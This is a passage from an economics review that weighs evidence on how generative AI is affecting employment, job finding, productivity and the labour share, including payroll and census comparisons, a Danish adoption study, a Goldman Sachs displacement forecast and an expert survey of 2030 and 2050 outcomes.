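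It is unclear how much of the gap is due to AI. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, it shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. However, the control may also remove part of AI's effect, since AI may be best at replacing the kind of knowledge colleges teach.

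Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI also boomed during the pandemic and then fell back. By November 2022 it had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level relative to other jobs, so the end of the boom cannot easily explain the decline since then.

A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in a large census survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and some young people may have found jobs at small firms outside the sample.

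Even the larger gap would lower the national employment rate only modestly. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. A shortfall of 21 points among these exposed young workers equals at most 1.2% of all jobs, or 0.7 percentage points of the employment rate, if none of those affected found other work. If the true gap is a sixth as large, as the census survey suggests, the effect is about 0.1 points.

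Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compare the recent decline in young workers' employment with declines after earlier recessions. They measure how much young workers' employment fell in industries exposed to generative AI relative to other industries, compared with the same change for older workers. This relative decline was about 16% in the recent period, compared with about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 one, both before generative AI. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, but recently they have not. The similar size of the three declines is a strong reason not to attribute all of the recent one to AI, but AI could still have caused part of it.

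### Fewer openings and longer searches

Two Federal Reserve banks have found that unemployed people are taking longer to find work. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young people. The reason is slower job finding rather than faster job loss.

The search-and-matching model predicts this pattern when automation leads firms to post fewer openings without laying anyone off. But it predicts the same pattern when firms post fewer openings for other reasons, such as high interest rates or caution about the economy.

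*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) confirms that job finding has slowed more in occupations highly exposed to AI. Their follow-up, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), attributes about half of the national slowdown since mid-2023 to workers in less exposed occupations. AI is unlikely to have affected those workers directly, so it probably explains no more than half of the slowdown.

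Studies of the whole labour market find even less. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, find a link between exposure and falling employment only for younger workers, and infer a slight effect on total unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant jump in graduates' unemployment from June to August 2026. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking as unemployed raises the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also shows no significant increase in 2026.

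In an analysis published on 14 October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks AI and jobs, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI.

These results count against models in which AI has already displaced a large share of workers, but they are consistent with either modest or large effects in the future. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was in use in about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If half of that use replaced a person, AI had taken over work equal to about 1.1 million jobs in three and a half years. Many of the people affected would have found other work by now, so the effect would be hard to see in national data even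 if AI use were about to grow tenfold.

### What happened where firms adopted AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it. To measure actual use, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared AI chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out.

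Two years after the launch, the average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out effects larger than 2%. The effect was also near zero among people who used chatbots daily and those who reported large productivity gains. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as in the American payroll data, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at those that did not.

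This is the best evidence against the view that AI caused the decline, but a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss a drop in hiring that AI caused at both. A firm that has not yet adopted AI may hire fewer juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon, or because it is losing customers to firms that already use AI. Studies of industrial robots had a similar problem, since firms with robots grew while their competitors shrank. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own.

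The survey is more informative about new tasks. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI policies said AI had given them entirely new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere. The new work included checking AI output and fitting AI tools into existing routines. Among all users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks. This supports the assumption in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model that automation and new work can arrive together. However, the survey measured how many people had new tasks, not how many hours those tasks took, so it cannot show how much of the lost work is replaced. Some of the new work may also be temporary, because better AI will need less checking.

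A null effect on pay and hours is consistent with very different models. AI may save too little to matter much, or its displacement and productivity effects may be large and cancel out. Workers may also be keeping the benefit as easier days at the same pay.

### Cost savings, productivity and the labour share

Experiments give a better idea of the cost saving. In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, AI raises productivity by 20% to 60% in controlled trials but by 15% to 30% in real workplaces. A worker who produces 15% to 30% more per hour needs 13% to 23% less time for each unit of work. This saving is smaller than the 27% in Acemoglu's forecast and much smaller than the 40% in Aghion and Bunel's. But the review dates from September 2025, so the savings from current systems are probably larger.

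More than 70% of the experiments cover simple, well-defined tasks, so their results may not carry over to complex work. In most of them, a person does the job with AI's help, so the results are a poor guide to the saving when AI does the job alone. Demand for skills such as writing and translation has fallen by 20% to 50% in online freelance markets, where clients can easily switch to AI.

Even when AI saves a lot of work, the number of jobs could rise or fall. EconoTimes reports that Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks that about 10 people with AI could do much of the analysis that the council had roughly 35 staff to do. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had increased demand for economists. Both could be right if cheaper analysis leads some offices to order much more of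 it.

National statistics do not yet show much about AI's effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 American labour productivity was growing by 1.9% a year and total factor productivity by 1.0%, while workers received 55.5% of output.

AI's contribution to these growth rates would be too small to detect. If people use AI in 1.4% of all work and it raises productivity there by 35%, it has added about 0.5% to output since late 2022, or 0.14 percentage points a year. Productivity growth often varies by more than a percentage point from year to year as businesses expand or cut back. Even a clear acceleration in productivity growth would not show whether AI was replacing people or helping them.

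The labour share is also hard to interpret, because it has been falling since the 1980s and higher profit margins could lower it as well as automation. Its level also depends on the definition. Korinek and colleagues start from 60%, about 4.5 percentage points above the figure that Karger and colleagues use, whereas their modest scenario lowers the share by only 0.6 points by 2030.

### Goldman Sachs's forecast

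The bank Goldman Sachs forecasts larger effects, mostly in the next recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that the bank's economist Joseph Briggs assumes AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. On that assumption, up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs to AI during the transition, and slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. In August 2025, Briggs and a colleague made the same productivity assumption but estimated that 6% to 7% of workers would be displaced, within a range of 3% to 14%.

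The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy was growing and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage-point rise in the national unemployment rate.

In June, Briggs estimated that the 9% amounts to 15 million workers over a decade. If they lose their jobs at an even pace and each takes six months to find another, about 750,000 of them are out of work at any time, which adds 0.4 points to the unemployment rate. If half of them lose their jobs in a two-year recession and take nine months to find another, the rate rises by about 1.7 points. The same amount of automation can therefore raise unemployment about four times as much if job losses are concentrated in a recession and people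 take longer to find work. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, AI also replaces people in 9% of work, but by 2030.

If Briggs is right about timing, the calm labour market of 2026 is only weak evidence that AI will not displace many people. But recessions would have eliminated some routine jobs even without new technology, and the historical pattern does not show how much each cause contributed.

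### A survey of economists and AI experts

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Their final sample was 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. It may not represent expert opinion well, because only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it.

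Respondents gave an overall forecast and separate forecasts for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that people can drive.
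- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows their median forecasts. Karger and colleagues did not ask about the employment rate, but the forecasts of participation and unemployment imply one.

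| | 2025 | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | – | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Implied employment rate | – | 58% | 56% | 55% | 52% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |

With rapid progress, most of the fall in employment comes from people leaving the labour force, so the unemployment rate would understate it. AI experts are more pessimistic about jobs. In the rapid scenario, they expect participation of 54% and unemployment of 8% in 2050, which implies an employment rate just below 50%.

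AI accounts for only part of the decline. The economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progresses slowly, mainly because the population is ageing. The difference between 59.2% and 55% is about 10 million people. This baseline is itself more pessimistic than the Congressional Budget Office's projection of 62.2% for 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey.

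The forecasts also imply higher pay. In 2050, the economy is 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast, and workers receive 45% of output instead of 50%, so their total income is about 12% higher. Since fewer people work, income per worker is about 20% higher. These figures are rough because they combine medians, but they are hard to reconcile with the additive model, in which robots lower pay and people stop working as a result. In the economists' forecasts, people leave the labour force even though pay is higher, perhaps because they are richer and retire early or because they cannot get the well-paid jobs.

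The median forecasts are very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80% range is 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050 and 1% to 7% for growth.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Economists' forecasts can differ because they disagree about what AI will be able to do or about how a given level of AI would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues can separate these causes by using the scenarios.

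Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.3% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a probability of 7% and the other 20%. Their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.16 percentage points. If both instead give rapid progress a probability of 14% and still expect 2.3% otherwise, but one expects rapid progress to bring growth of 2.5% and the other 7%, their overall forecasts differ by 0.63 points.

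Karger and colleagues apply a more elaborate version of this comparison to the real answers and find that the second kind of disagreement, about the economics, matters more. This finding contradicts Cunningham's earlier argument that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve. It also suggests that better forecasts of AI's abilities alone would leave most of the dispute about growth and jobs unresolved.

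The finding is less certain for 2050 than for 2030. The scenarios specify what AI can do only up to 2030, so two people who agree on a scenario may still expect very different AI in 2050. The method would count this difference as disagreement about the economy. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists' forecasts were inconsistent with the method's assumptions.

### Why growth forecasts are so far apart

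Some models of near-full automation predict much faster growth than the economists' 3.5%. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year, and other work that discusses growth of around 30%.

The fast models assume that machines can do nearly everything, including building more machines. Output then grows as fast as the stock of machines:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out

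If owners reinvest 40% of output, 10% of machines wear out each year, and a dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, a fully automated economy grows by 30% a year. But the American capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so a dollar of capital now produces only about 29 cents of output a year. At that rate, the economy would grow by just over 1% a year. Full automation leads to explosive growth only if machines are cheap relative to what they produce, or if AI keeps making them better.

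A model with partial automation can easily produce the economists' forecast. If σ is one, AI could make the economy 25% larger by doing half of all work at 36% lower cost. Spread over 25 years, that gain is roughly the extra growth in the rapid scenario. If σ is well below one, the remaining human tasks limit output, and even very cheap AI might add little more than 25%.

Growth could also be slow even if AI meets the survey's definition of capability. The definition requires AI to match people on cost and reliability but not to be cheaper, and automation that doesn't cut costs adds almost nothing to output.

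Adoption may also be slow. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. They point out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants, chips and data centres take years to build. These reasons are convincing for 2030 but weaker for 2050, because AI that could do research and run factories better than people could also speed up construction and adoption.
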